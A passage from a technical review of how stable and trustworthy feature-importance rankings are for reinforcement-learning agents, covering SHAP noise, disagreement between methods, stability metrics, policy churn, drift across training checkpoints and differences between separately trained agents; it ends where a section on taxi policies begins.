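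The noise floor keeps the states fixed, so it leaves out variation from the choice of states. An experiment on ordinary prediction models in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) suggests how much this can matter. When 50 models were each trained and explained on a different split of the data, the order of 37% of feature pairs was unstable. When all the models shared the same training data and test examples, this fell to 23%. The paper attributes the difference to the choice of test examples, although the training data had varied as well. Agents are more exposed to this problem because each one generates its own states. A comparison of two agents should therefore include a second check that ranks the same agent's features on fresh episodes.

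### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods often disagree with each other much more than reruns of one method do. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, several methods related to SHAP, and attention weights on language models, and found that in most cases none of them agreed. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

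Much of this disagreement would remain even with unlimited computation, so it isn't estimation error. For the lander that never reads horizontal velocity, the marginal and conditional scores are both exact, but their rankings have a correlation of only 0.5.

There is less evidence for agents. Xiong and colleagues ran seven methods on the same agents but scored each method separately and did not report how well the rankings matched. Remman and colleagues compared KernelSHAP and causal SHAP on one robot arm and found that they partly disagreed. When the arm pushed the lever, both methods gave the gripper opening the lowest score for moving the joints and gave the lever's current angle a high score. They divided the credit differently between the joint angles and the distances to the lever, but these features contain much of the same information about the arm's position, so the methods agree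 for a user who only needs to know that the arm relies on its position.

Neely and colleagues object to judging a feature-importance method by its rank correlation with another method. If the two disagree, either or both may be wrong, and if they agree, they may share a flaw. A comparison of stability between agents or environments therefore has to use one method with the same settings throughout.

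### Scores that jump over time

SHAP scores every feature at every time step, so it's natural to plot the scores over an episode and look for changes. Engelhardt and colleagues did this for Swimmer, whose two joints swing back and forth. For one joint, the score of the tip's sideways velocity started strongly positive, fell steeply to strongly negative around step 10, and rose again around step 25. One might conclude that the feature's role changed suddenly at these points.

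Engelhardt and colleagues warn that this reading is wrong. Because of the efficiency axiom, the scores have to jump whenever the action does:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(t+1) - \sum_j \phi_j(t) = a(t+1) - a(t).$$

The Swimmer agent switches abruptly between turning the joint one way and turning it the other. If the action goes from 0.9 to −0.9 around an average of zero, the scores must fall by 1.8 in total, and most of that fall comes from a feature that accounts for most of the action. That feature's importance can stay the same, because scores of 0.7 and −0.7 have the same absolute size.

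Some jumps do reflect a change in what drives the action. If tilt's score drops from 0.7 to 0.1 while velocity's rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the action is the same but is now attributed mainly to velocity. Plotting the action above the scores, as Engelhardt and colleagues do, makes it easier to distinguish these jumps from those that occur because the action reversed. A stability measure based on signed scores would not separate the two, and would make an agent that often reverses its actions look inconsistent.

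### Stability between neighbouring states

The stability measure in XRL-Bench, relative input stability, comes from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. If $e_x$ is the list of scores for state $x$ and $\mathcal{N}_x$ is a set of nearby states, then

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}_x} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x} \right\rVert_p}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)} .$$

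The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero when the input barely changes. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability.

The measure can be high even when the policy is smooth and the scores are exact. The toy policy sets the side-booster command to $0.5\,v_x + 2\,\theta$, so with a background tilt of 0.05, tilt's score is $2(\theta - 0.05)$. At a tilt of 0.10, increasing the tilt by 10% raises its score from 0.10 to 0.12, or 20%, a ratio of 2. At a tilt of 0.06, the same relative increase raises the score from 0.020 to 0.032, or 60%, a ratio of 6. The second ratio is higher only because the original score is closer to zero. The formula is also undefined when an input is zero, as LunarLander's leg flags are for most of a flight, unless the software makes an exception.

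Xiong and colleagues obtained these scores for the four tasks with lists of features:

| Method | Basketball game | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | **1.02** | 2.65 | 30.73 | 11.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.26 | **2.62** | 21.10 | **7.36** |
| GradientSHAP | 1.42 | 3.13 | 18.52 | 10.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 2.80 | **13.71** | 10.34 |
| SARFA | 1.07 | 6.41 | 54.19 | 10.42 |
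| Perturbation saliency | 1.36 | 4.88 | 54.69 | 11.94 |
| TabularLIME | 1.90 | 2.87 | 34.06 | 14.69 |

Xiong and colleagues consider DeepSHAP the most stable method overall, but the most stable method varies by task. SARFA, a perturbation method that focuses on the chosen action, ranks second in the basketball game and last in Lunar Lander. In the two tasks with image inputs, integrated gradients is the most stable in Breakout and DeepSHAP in Pong. Some gaps are tiny, such as the 1% between DeepSHAP and TabularSHAP in Lunar Lander.

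Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes, so their stability measure counts only neighbours for which the model makes the same prediction. The formula in XRL-Bench omits this condition, so if a small change in the input makes the lander fire a different engine, a correct change in the explanation can count as instability. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a version that divides by the change in the network's raw outputs, which partly allows for a model that reacts strongly to a small change.

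da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, report a more striking result. They trained agents for Cart Pole and LunarLander, and alongside each one a network that predicts the next state $s'$ from the current state and action. They scored each feature by how strongly the predicted next state responds to it, $\mathbb{E}\,|\partial s'/\partial s_i|$, and measured how much the scores varied across nearby states. The variance was 96% lower than that of random attribution in Cart Pole (0.003 against 0.076) and 68% lower in LunarLander (0.023 against 0.074). The headline figure of 82% is the average of the two.

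Random attribution is a weak baseline for stability. Its scores have a variance close to 0.083, that of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which suggests that it drew new scores for every state. Almost any method that responds smoothly to its input would be more stable. Random scores are useful for checking that a measure works, and both Conti and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues include them for comparison. But da Costa Cunha and colleagues conclude that their explanations are more trustworthy than correlational ones, and to support that they would have needed to compare them with a method such as SHAP or integrated gradients.

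The scores also describe the environment more than the agent. The prediction network takes the action as an input, so its response to pole angle reflects how poles fall, whatever the policy does. The laws of motion in these tasks are mostly smooth, which would make the scores steady for any agent. da Costa Cunha and colleagues point out that pole angle ranks first in Cart Pole, as physics would suggest, but an agent that ignored pole angle could get much the same ranking.

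Even a well-measured stability between neighbouring states says nothing about stability between agents. Relative input stability compares two nearby states under a single policy, so no other policy enters the calculation. Consider two landers with linear policies, one with a weight of 1 on tilt and 0.1 on angular velocity, and the other with these weights reversed. With the same background data, each SHAP value is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. The weight cancels in the relative change:

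$$\frac{e_{x,j} - e_{x',j}}{e_{x,j}} = \frac{x_j - x'_j}{x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j]} .$$

The two landers therefore have the same relative input stability in every state. If tilt and angular velocity vary by similar amounts, the landers' importance rankings are exact opposites.

A ranking can also change between environments. Suppose a lander's command is $\theta + 0.5\,v_x$, where $\theta$ is tilt and $v_x$ is horizontal velocity. In calm air, tilt typically differs from its average by 0.10 and horizontal velocity by 0.05. Multiplying by the coefficients gives importance scores of 0.10 and 0.025. In wind, the differences grow to 0.15 and 0.40, and the scores to 0.15 and 0.20. The ranking reverses, even though the policy is the same and its explanations still change smoothly from state to state. Detecting such a reversal requires running the agent in both environments and comparing the two rankings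 with the noise floor in each.

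## How rankings change during one training run

A ranking should change while an agent learns. An untrained lander fires its engines more or less arbitrarily, while a trained one responds to its speed and tilt, so a faithful method has to rank their features differently. Training also changes which states the agent visits as it improves, and the background data that stand in for hidden features may still come from an earlier, worse version of the agent.

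### Policy, states and background data

For a linear policy, a feature's importance under KernelSHAP is a product of two terms:

$$\text{FI}_j = |w_j|\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\,|x_j - b_j| ,$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight in the policy, $d$ is the distribution of the explained states, and $b_j$ is the feature's average in the background data. A change in $w_j$ is a true change in what the policy relies on. Changes in $d$ or $b_j$ can reorder the features while the policy stays the same.

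Suppose a lander's throttle depends equally on vertical velocity and tilt. Early in training, the lander descends at an average speed of 1.0, and someone saves those states as background data. Later, it descends at about 0.30, typically varying by 0.05, while its tilt varies by 0.10 around zero. With fresh background data, tilt ranks first, with a score of 0.10 compared with 0.05 for vertical velocity. With the old data, vertical velocity ranks first, with 0.70 compared with 0.10 for tilt, because each velocity score now includes the gap between the old and new average speeds.

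Fresh background data fix this problem for a single checkpoint, but they don't make checkpoints comparable. If each checkpoint gets its own states and background, all the terms in the formula change at once. Measuring how the policy changed requires using the same states for every checkpoint.

### Policy churn

The policy itself can change much faster than the return does. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents that estimate the return of each action and take the action with the highest estimate, known as the greedy action. The best-known agent of this kind is the deep Q-network, or DQN. They measured the change between two policies as

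$$\overline{W}(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Bigl[\tfrac12\sum_a \bigl|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\bigr|\Bigr],$$

which for greedy policies is the share of states where the chosen action differs. In a typical run on Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. When the researchers asked over 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000.

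Most of this churn doesn't seem to improve the agent. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states. Over ten million updates, a DQN agent's chosen action in the average state changes roughly a million times, whereas the predicted label for the average image in a simple digit-recognition task changes about ten times during training.

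Schaul and colleagues ruled out some obvious causes. Churn continued when they froze the distribution of training data, and most of the swaps were between actions with different effects. Churn fell sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear model, and it was lower where the best action's estimate was further ahead of the second-best. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, explain that each update trains the network on a small batch of states but also shifts its outputs for other states, because all states share the same weights. They found that churn also affects agents that learn a policy directly, and that penalizing these unintended shifts reduced churn and improved learning.

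Neither paper measured feature importance, so the size of churn's effect on rankings is unknown. It probably depends on which output is being explained. If two actions have estimated returns of 5.00 and 4.99, an update that shifts one of them by 0.02 can change the greedy action. Scores that explain the choice, coded as 1 or 0, may then change completely in that state, while scores that explain the estimated returns hardly change. Averaging over many states should reduce both changes. Still, a ranking from one late checkpoint of a DQN agent describes a policy whose greedy action would change in one state out of 20 after the next update.

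The closest evidence on ranks comes from language models, and it concerns features that form inside the network rather than its inputs. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the most important internal features at consecutive checkpoints. Their order settled early under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, but kept changing under reinforcement learning, with some features becoming prominent only later in training.

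### Training the explanation alongside the agent

Recomputing Shapley values from scratch every time the policy changes takes a lot of computation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek present FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to produce the values. These networks can keep training alongside the agent, but their explanations can lag behind its current policy.

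To explain behaviour, the method uses two networks. The characteristic model $\hat\pi$ estimates each coalition's payoff, here an action probability. It receives a state in which a value outside the normal range marks each hidden feature, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p^\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{C}}\,\bigl|\pi(s,a)-\hat\pi(s,a\mid\mathcal{C};\beta)\bigr|^2 .$$

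Here $p^\pi$ is the distribution of states the policy visits, and $\beta$ is the network's weights. The loss generally can't reach zero. For example, if two equally common states look identical once some features are hidden, and the policy takes a given action with probability 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other, the network's best prediction is the average, 0.6. This average is the conditional payoff that SVERL defines for behaviour.

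The Shapley model $\hat\phi$ then learns to divide the payoffs among the features:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a,\mathcal{C}}\Bigl[\Bigl(\Delta(\mathcal{C})-\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\hat\phi_i\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\Delta(\mathcal{C})$ is the coalition's payoff minus the payoff with no features known, $\hat\phi_i$ is the model's score for feature $i$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Training samples coalitions in proportion to their KernelSHAP weights. A final correction adds the same amount to every score so that they sum to the payoff with all features known minus the payoff with none, as efficiency requires. For example, if knowing all eight features raises an action's probability from 0.25 to 0.85, the scores should sum to 0.60. If the raw scores sum to 0.52, the correction adds 0.01 to each.

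Errors in the first network carry over to the second, and the answers from both depend on whichever policy produced their recent training data. With perfect training, both networks would give exact answers.

Beechey and Şimşek tested how accurate the method's explanations stay as the agent learns, using the two-letter version of Mastermind. This version has only 53 states and eight features, so the true Shapley values can be calculated at every stage. They trained a DQN agent and the explanation networks together, this time explaining the agent's predictions of its return. For every update to the policy, they updated the explanation networks 1, 2, 10 or 50 times.

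The error started low at every ratio, because an untrained agent's value estimates barely depend on the features and an untrained explainer outputs scores near zero. When the agent's return rose sharply, the error spiked at the 1:1 and 2:1 ratios but stayed relatively low at 10:1 and 50:1. The same pattern appeared for the other explanation targets and in a small grid world, except that the ratio made little difference for behaviour in the grid world, perhaps because the error there was already small.

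A learned explanation is least reliable when the agent is learning fastest, which is also when a developer would most like to see what changed. The experiment measured the average squared error of the scores, not how often features swapped places. The low error at the start doesn't show that the ranking is reliable then, because the scores are all close to zero and even small errors could reorder the features.

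One way to tell lag in the explainer from a real change in what the agent relies on is to freeze the agent and keep training the explainer on fresh states. A frozen agent can't change what it relies on, so if the ranking keeps moving in one direction, the earlier ranking was out of date.

### Explaining a new policy with old data

Joint training reuses the data that the agent learns from, and older policies gathered much of it. Beechey and Şimşek try to correct for this with importance weighting, which counts each stored state more or less heavily depending on how likely the current policy $\pi$ is to take the recorded action:

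$$\mathcal{L}(\beta)\approx\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)}\,\ell(s_t;\beta)\right].$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is the store of old data, $\pi_t$ is the policy that acted when the data was collected, and $\ell$ is the loss for one state. If the old policy took the action with probability 0.2 and the current one would take it with probability 0.8, the state gets a weight of four.

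In Mastermind, weighting the data from old policies reduced the characteristic model's error, but not to the level reached by training on fresh data from the final policy. This isn't surprising, because each weight compares the old and final policies only on the choice made in one state, while how often an agent reaches that state depends on all its earlier choices. Weighting also can't add states that the old policies never visited.

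The results also depended on how the weights were applied. In the grid world, raw weights gave worse results than no weights, and the method helped only after the researchers divided each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch. Limiting the weights to a range around 1, a common way to stabilise training, made the results worse. For anyone who can still run the agent, recording new episodes is simpler and more accurate.

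### Tracking where an action stays the same

A method that queries the policy directly, with no background data and no learned explainer, can't go stale in these ways. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, describe one for tasks with discrete states. For a chosen state, it finds the robustness region, the connected set of similar states in which the agent takes the same action:

1. Start from the chosen state and record the agent's action.
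2. Change one feature by the smallest possible step, such as moving the agent one square, and query the policy again. Do this for every feature.
3. Keep the altered states in which the action is unchanged, and repeat step 2 from each of them.
4. Stop when every further change leads to a different action or to a state already checked.

The search also finds the smallest changes that make the agent act differently. Both results are exact, so if either one differs between two checkpoints, the policies differ too.

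Elashkin and Grumberg applied this to Taxi, in which a taxi on a small grid collects a passenger from one landmark and drives to another. They compared a DQN agent at the start, midpoint and end of training. In one state, where the taxi is already at the passenger's location, the untrained agent tried to drive north into a wall, and its region covered nine states with no obvious connection. At the midpoint and the end, the agent picked up the passenger, and the region had shrunk to three states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action. The trained policy therefore depends on both locations in this state and correctly ignores the destination.

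In another state, the taxi has to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained agent drove north, and changing any part of the state changed its action, so its region contained only that state. The fully trained agent drove south, and its region covered 125 states.

A settled policy can therefore have a small region or a large one, depending on how much precision the action needs. The results also suggest that parts of a policy settle at different times. Halfway through training, the taxi's pickup behaviour had reached its final form while its navigation was still erratic, and a ranking averaged over all states would blend the two. However, two states from one task are limited evidence for a general claim, and the search may include states the taxi could never reach.

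### Importance maps and SHAP rankings at successive checkpoints

Researchers have compared saliency maps across checkpoints since at least 2017, when Greydanus and colleagues saved Atari agents every ten million frames. They showed each saved version the same frames, taken from games played by fully trained agents, and compared the resulting maps by eye. In Breakout, the maps were unfocused at first and later centred on the ball and paddle. In Space Invaders, the maps highlighted the shield above the ship for half-trained agents and individual targets for trained ones.

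Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, measured how saliency maps change during training. For each of six Atari games, they took 100 images from a trained agent's play, computed saliency maps for them at successive points in training, and compared the maps with a model of where expert human players look. The average correlation between the two rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it, and this measure correlated strongly with the game score (0.813).

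Because the images stayed the same, the change must come from the networks. The link with the score is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Averaging the maps over five separately trained agents also smooths out the fluctuations of any single run. The value started at 0.170. Even an untrained network responds more to some parts of the screen than others, so an early ranking can look sensible before the agent has learned anything.

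Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, ranked whole objects instead of pixels, which is closer to a ranking of named features. They followed agents through training on three versions of Pong. In all three, attention to the agent's own paddle emerged late, as the score rose. When they forced trained agents to choose between two balls, the agents' relative attention to the balls matched which one they tended to hit. Not every agent's maps become more focused during training. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a curiosity-driven agent's maps did, but a DQN agent's maps stayed diffuse throughout. These two agents were chosen because they differed so clearly.

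Studies that follow SHAP rankings through training are fewer and weaker. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to run three factory air compressors. The current level of one compressor ranked first after five training iterations, but air pressure ranked first in the fully trained agent. They calculated SHAP values from randomly sampled states (1,024 as background and 120 to explain), so the change presumably comes from the policy and not from the states each version visited.

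Bezold and colleagues say that SHAP "incorrectly identified" the compressor level as most relevant in the early agent, and that attributions are meaningful only once an agent has learned sensible control. This mistakes a flaw in the policy for a flaw in the explanation. A barely trained network may well depend on the compressor level, and a faithful method should then rank it first. The ranking also changed less than their account suggests, because the same compressor's level still ranked above the forecast of air demand in the trained agent.

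In *SafeRL-Lite*, Mishra, Vi and colleagues (2025) plot SHAP scores by episode for a DQN agent learning Cart Pole. The scores fluctuate early on, then pole angle dominates. The paper attributes the fluctuation to the model's uncertainty and the later steadiness to the policy settling. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper reports no noise floor, so sampling error could account for some of the movement. The plots may also be mislabelled, because they show pole angle as feature 0, which is cart position in the standard version of Cart Pole.

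*Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) ran SHAP on a cyberattack agent at episodes 10 and 25, but notes that such snapshots don't show how the agent's preferences developed between them. Two snapshots are also too few to distinguish a trend from a fluctuation. More careful comparisons may be rare. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that only two of 29 works on summarising policies compared one policy with another.

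### Telling convergence from drift

A flat return curve doesn't show that the ranking has settled, since churn continues after performance levels off. A direct test compares late checkpoints with each other:

1. Save a series of checkpoints after the return has levelled off. Run each for enough episodes to confirm that their returns are equal to within the measurement error.
2. Pool states from all of these checkpoints, so that none is judged mainly on situations it never meets. Set some aside as background data and explain the rest, using the same two sets every time.
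3. Rank the features at each checkpoint, and rerun the method on each one to find the noise floor. The reruns should use the same background data as the comparison.
4. Calculate the rank correlation for every pair of checkpoints and plot it against the amount of training between them.

The shape of the plot matters more than any single correlation. Suppose reruns on one checkpoint have a correlation of 0.95. The results might then look like one of these rows:

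| Pattern | 1 checkpoint apart | 5 apart | 20 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Fluctuation around a stable average | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Drift | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

In the second row, the ranking changes from one checkpoint to the next without an overall trend, as churn might cause. Averaging the importance scores over several checkpoints would give a more reliable order. In the third row, averaging would hide that the agent's reliance on its features is still changing, although its return is steady.

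Measuring $\overline{W}$ on the same states helps explain why a ranking drifts. If the actions change too, the agent is moving between different ways of earning the same return. If the actions stay almost the same, the network may be shifting its reliance between features that carry the same information, like the arrow and the distance on the road signs. With marginal filling-in, another possibility is that the network's response has changed only for combinations of values that never occur.

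## Why separately trained agents can give different rankings

Published importance rankings often come from a single training run. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), for example, describes agents that learn to balance and steer a simulated bicycle, and gives a SHAP ranking for one of them, "agent 1". Training again with a different seed changes the network's starting weights and the random actions the agent tries during training. The new agent may earn the same return and still give a different ranking. It may have learned to act differently, in which case a faithful ranking should change, or it may act in exactly the same way but compute its actions from different features.

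Choosing which agent to explain can also introduce bias. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that selecting which seeds to report gives researchers many chances to find a good result by luck. Someone who trains ten agents could likewise choose to explain the one whose ranking makes the most sense.

### Agents that behave differently

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much behaviour varies between training runs. They trained agents on 18 simulated movement tasks, with ten seeds per task and two algorithms. Their measure is the average difference between the policies of two runs,

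$$\mathcal{V} = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(\pi^{(i)}(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi^{(j)}(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the difference between two distributions over actions and $\mu$ pools the states that all the trained policies visit.

Both algorithms earned high returns, but their policies differed greatly between seeds. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one agent began with a small hop, another walked, and a third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump, all from the same starting position.

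Near-ties between actions help explain this. In these algorithms, the probability of an action depends on its estimated return $Q$ and a temperature $\alpha$, roughly as $\pi(a\mid s)\propto \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. Suppose one run estimates a return of 5.0 for starting to walk and 4.9 for hopping, and another run has the estimates reversed. At a temperature of 0.01, the first agent almost always walks and the second almost always hops. At a temperature of 1, they walk with probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475, so the small difference in estimated returns has little effect on their behavior.

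Hussing and colleagues used this to make runs more alike. Their method raises the temperature in states where two return estimates within the same run disagree, and lowers it as the estimates converge. With suitable settings, it reduced the difference between runs by a factor of about 100 while reducing return only slightly. The distance between the actions the agents took also fell, so they weren't merely acting more randomly. In the cheetah comparison, every agent trained this way started with a wide jump.

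Hussing and colleagues did not compute feature attributions, so nobody knows how much steadier the rankings became. Differences in behaviour should affect a ranking because the policies respond differently to the features and visit different states. Visiting different states can be enough to reverse a ranking, as happened for the lander in wind.

Using the same pooled states and background data for every agent, as for checkpoints, would leave only the differences that come from the policies. The networks' internal representations may also depend on behaviour. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the policies that runs reach can affect how well representations agree between agents trained from different seeds.

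### Differences between algorithms

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of separately trained agents in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, learn to estimate the returns of actions and reuse stored experience. The other two, A2C and PPO, learn a policy directly from fresh experience. For each agent, the researchers scored the pixels by tracing the network's output back to them, added up the scores within each object on the screen, and averaged the totals over a fixed set of images. This gave them a profile of how much each object contributes to the network's output.

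In Breakout, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the profile for DQN and QR-DQN and about 20% for A2C and PPO. Differences in skill can't fully explain this, because QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored around 400. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN at times lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks affected none of the agents. So the profiles showed a real difference in what the agents depended on, which could not be seen from their scores in the normal game.

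To test whether profiles differ by algorithm in general, Beylier and colleagues ranked all 780 pairs of agents in each game by the distance between their profiles. The test statistic compares the average rank of pairs from different algorithms with that of pairs from the same one:

$$R = \frac{\bar r_{\text{between}} - \bar r_{\text{within}}}{390}.$$

The statistic is about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference, and 1 if every pair from the same algorithm is closer than every pair from different algorithms. It was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man.

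These values don't show that agents from one algorithm have the same ranking. DQN agents could vary a good deal among themselves and still produce a high $R$ if the algorithms differed even more. The comparison also counts each algorithm's settings as part of the algorithm. The researchers attribute some of the DQN agents' reliance on bricks to the store of old experience.

Qian and colleagues used SHAP to compare DQN, A2C and PPO agents. In LunarLander, vertical velocity ranked first for all three. Height came second for PPO and DQN, and horizontal position came second for A2C. The agreement on the top feature is reassuring, but we can't tell from this comparison why second place differed, because each agent supplied its own states, so the policies and the states varied together. The agents also weren't equally good. A simple imitation of the DQN agent earned about twice the original's return,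 which suggests that the DQN agent had a lot left to learn.

Their Atari results are even harder to compare. The A2C agent was the one that never varied its action in Ms. Pac-Man and so had negligible importance scores. In RoadRunner, the A2C agent also chose a single action in all 278,159 recorded states. If these agents' rankings differ from PPO's, the difference isn't evidence of which features A2C agents rely on.

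The features in these games are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. Each agent presumably learns its own, so feature 13 of the PPO agent has no particular connection to feature 13 of the DQN agent. Swapping two of these features inside a single network, along with the weights applied to them, would change the ranking without changing the agent's behavior. Comparing rankings across agents only makes sense for features that mean the same thing in each, such as height or tilt.

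*Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes several types of agent trained on a simple model of the climate and the economy. The SHAP plots were somewhat similar within an agent type but very different across types. One feature had opposite effects in A2C and PPO. A ranking by absolute SHAP value would not show that disagreement, because a feature can have the same rank in two agents while pushing them in opposite directions.

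When only one agent is trained per algorithm, a difference between algorithms could just be a difference between seeds. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a language model trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to speak in a conversation. A measure of how much the model's decisions depended on its written reasoning changed sign across three seeds. They warn that someone comparing two reward schemes with one run each could mistake this variation for an effect of the reward.

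### Agreement across seeds

The most direct test would be to train many agents by reward, changing only the seed, and rank the same named features with SHAP each time. Almost no such tests seem to have been published. The Atari study comes closest, but it scores objects instead of named features and doesn't report how well the rankings agree among agents trained with the same algorithm.

Bezold and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence. They trained agents to control several configurations of an air-compressor system, and air pressure ranked first in every one, followed by the nearest forecast of demand. In the more complex configurations, the compressor levels began to overlap in importance with some forecasts. As in LunarLander, the top of the ranking was steadier than the rest. But both the tasks and the agents differed, and pressure may be so central to the task that any competent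 controller must use it.

A study of ordinary prediction models shows how to measure agreement across seeds. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a football match's goal difference from 17 counts of events such as passes and saves. They trained each model with five seeds, ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings from every pair of seeds.

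| Model | Matches from top European leagues | University matches |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Neural network | 0.909 | 0.231 |

All the models learned only from the European matches, so each row describes the same five models on two sets of data. The neural networks had nearly equal prediction errors on the European matches and gave similar rankings there. On the university matches, their rankings agreed about as much as unrelated rankings would. With 17 features, correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of 0.25. The random forest combines many decision trees, which probably averages out most of the effect of the seed.

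The seed in this experiment also determined the background data for SHAP, so the correlations reflect both differences in training and estimation error. A version of the experiment for agents should separate the two and also report how closely the agents' actions agree.

### Identical behaviour from different features

Researchers call a collection of about equally good models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, define it as all the models in a class $F$ whose loss $L$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best model's:

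$$\mathcal{R} = \{f\in F : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}.$$

Agents could be grouped by high return instead of low loss. This condition would be loose, because a simulated cheetah that hops and one that walks could both meet it. A stricter condition requires the policies to behave identically, but even then their feature-importance rankings can differ.

Suppose a lander has two tilt sensors whose readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal and have mean zero. Policies that use $x_1$, $x_2$, their average, or $3x_1-2x_2$ all give the same commands. As with the robot arm's joint angle and its distance to the lever, marginal filling-in recovers each policy's own weights, while conditional filling-in splits the credit equally because each reading determines the other.

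| Policy | Marginal importance ($x_1:x_2$) | Conditional importance ($x_1:x_2$) | Command if $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2$ sticks at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1:0 | 1:1 | 0.10 |
| $x_2$ | 0:1 | 1:1 | 0.40 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1:1 | 1:1 | 0.25 |
| $3x_1-2x_2$ | 3:2 | 1:1 | −0.50 |

Conditional filling-in does perfectly on a stability test here, and marginal filling-in does badly. But when the second sensor sticks, the first policy behaves as before, the second overreacts, and the last fires the boosters in the wrong direction. Only the marginal scores indicated this risk. Conditional scores correctly reflect that the two readings carry the same information in normal flight, much as Beechey and colleagues describe the arrow and the distance on the road signs as similarly informative. But an engineer choosing a backup sensor needs to know which sensor the policy reads.

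The random seed alone can determine which of two features ranks higher. Suppose the policy is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and the two inputs are always equal. Each training update changes a weight in proportion to its input, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. Training only has to make them add up to 1. If one seed starts the weights at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If another starts them at −0.2 and 0.4, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. The two agents behave identically, but their marginal rankings are reversed because they started with different random weights.

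The same is true of the weights that connect two identical inputs to the first layer of a neural network. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each update, would gradually remove the difference between the two inputs' weights. The two features would then be nearly tied in importance, and estimation noise could decide their order. If the features are strongly correlated but not equal, training can distinguish them, but relying on one rather than the other makes little difference to the rewards.

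Beylier and colleagues may have found a real case of duplicate information. They trained agents to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles and press the one of four buttons indicated by a colour on a display. When the buttons stay in fixed positions, an agent can find them by sensing its own joints and muscles, and hardly needs to see them. Agents trained with buttons that moved relied significantly more on seeing the buttons. They also scored far lower, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the two groups differed in more than which source of information they used.

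### A hundred taxi policies

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) tested whether networks that behave identically give different rankings. In their task, a taxi must collect and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The first job is always the same, but later passengers and destinations are random. The policy receives ten features, including the taxi's position, its fuel and the number of jobs it has done.

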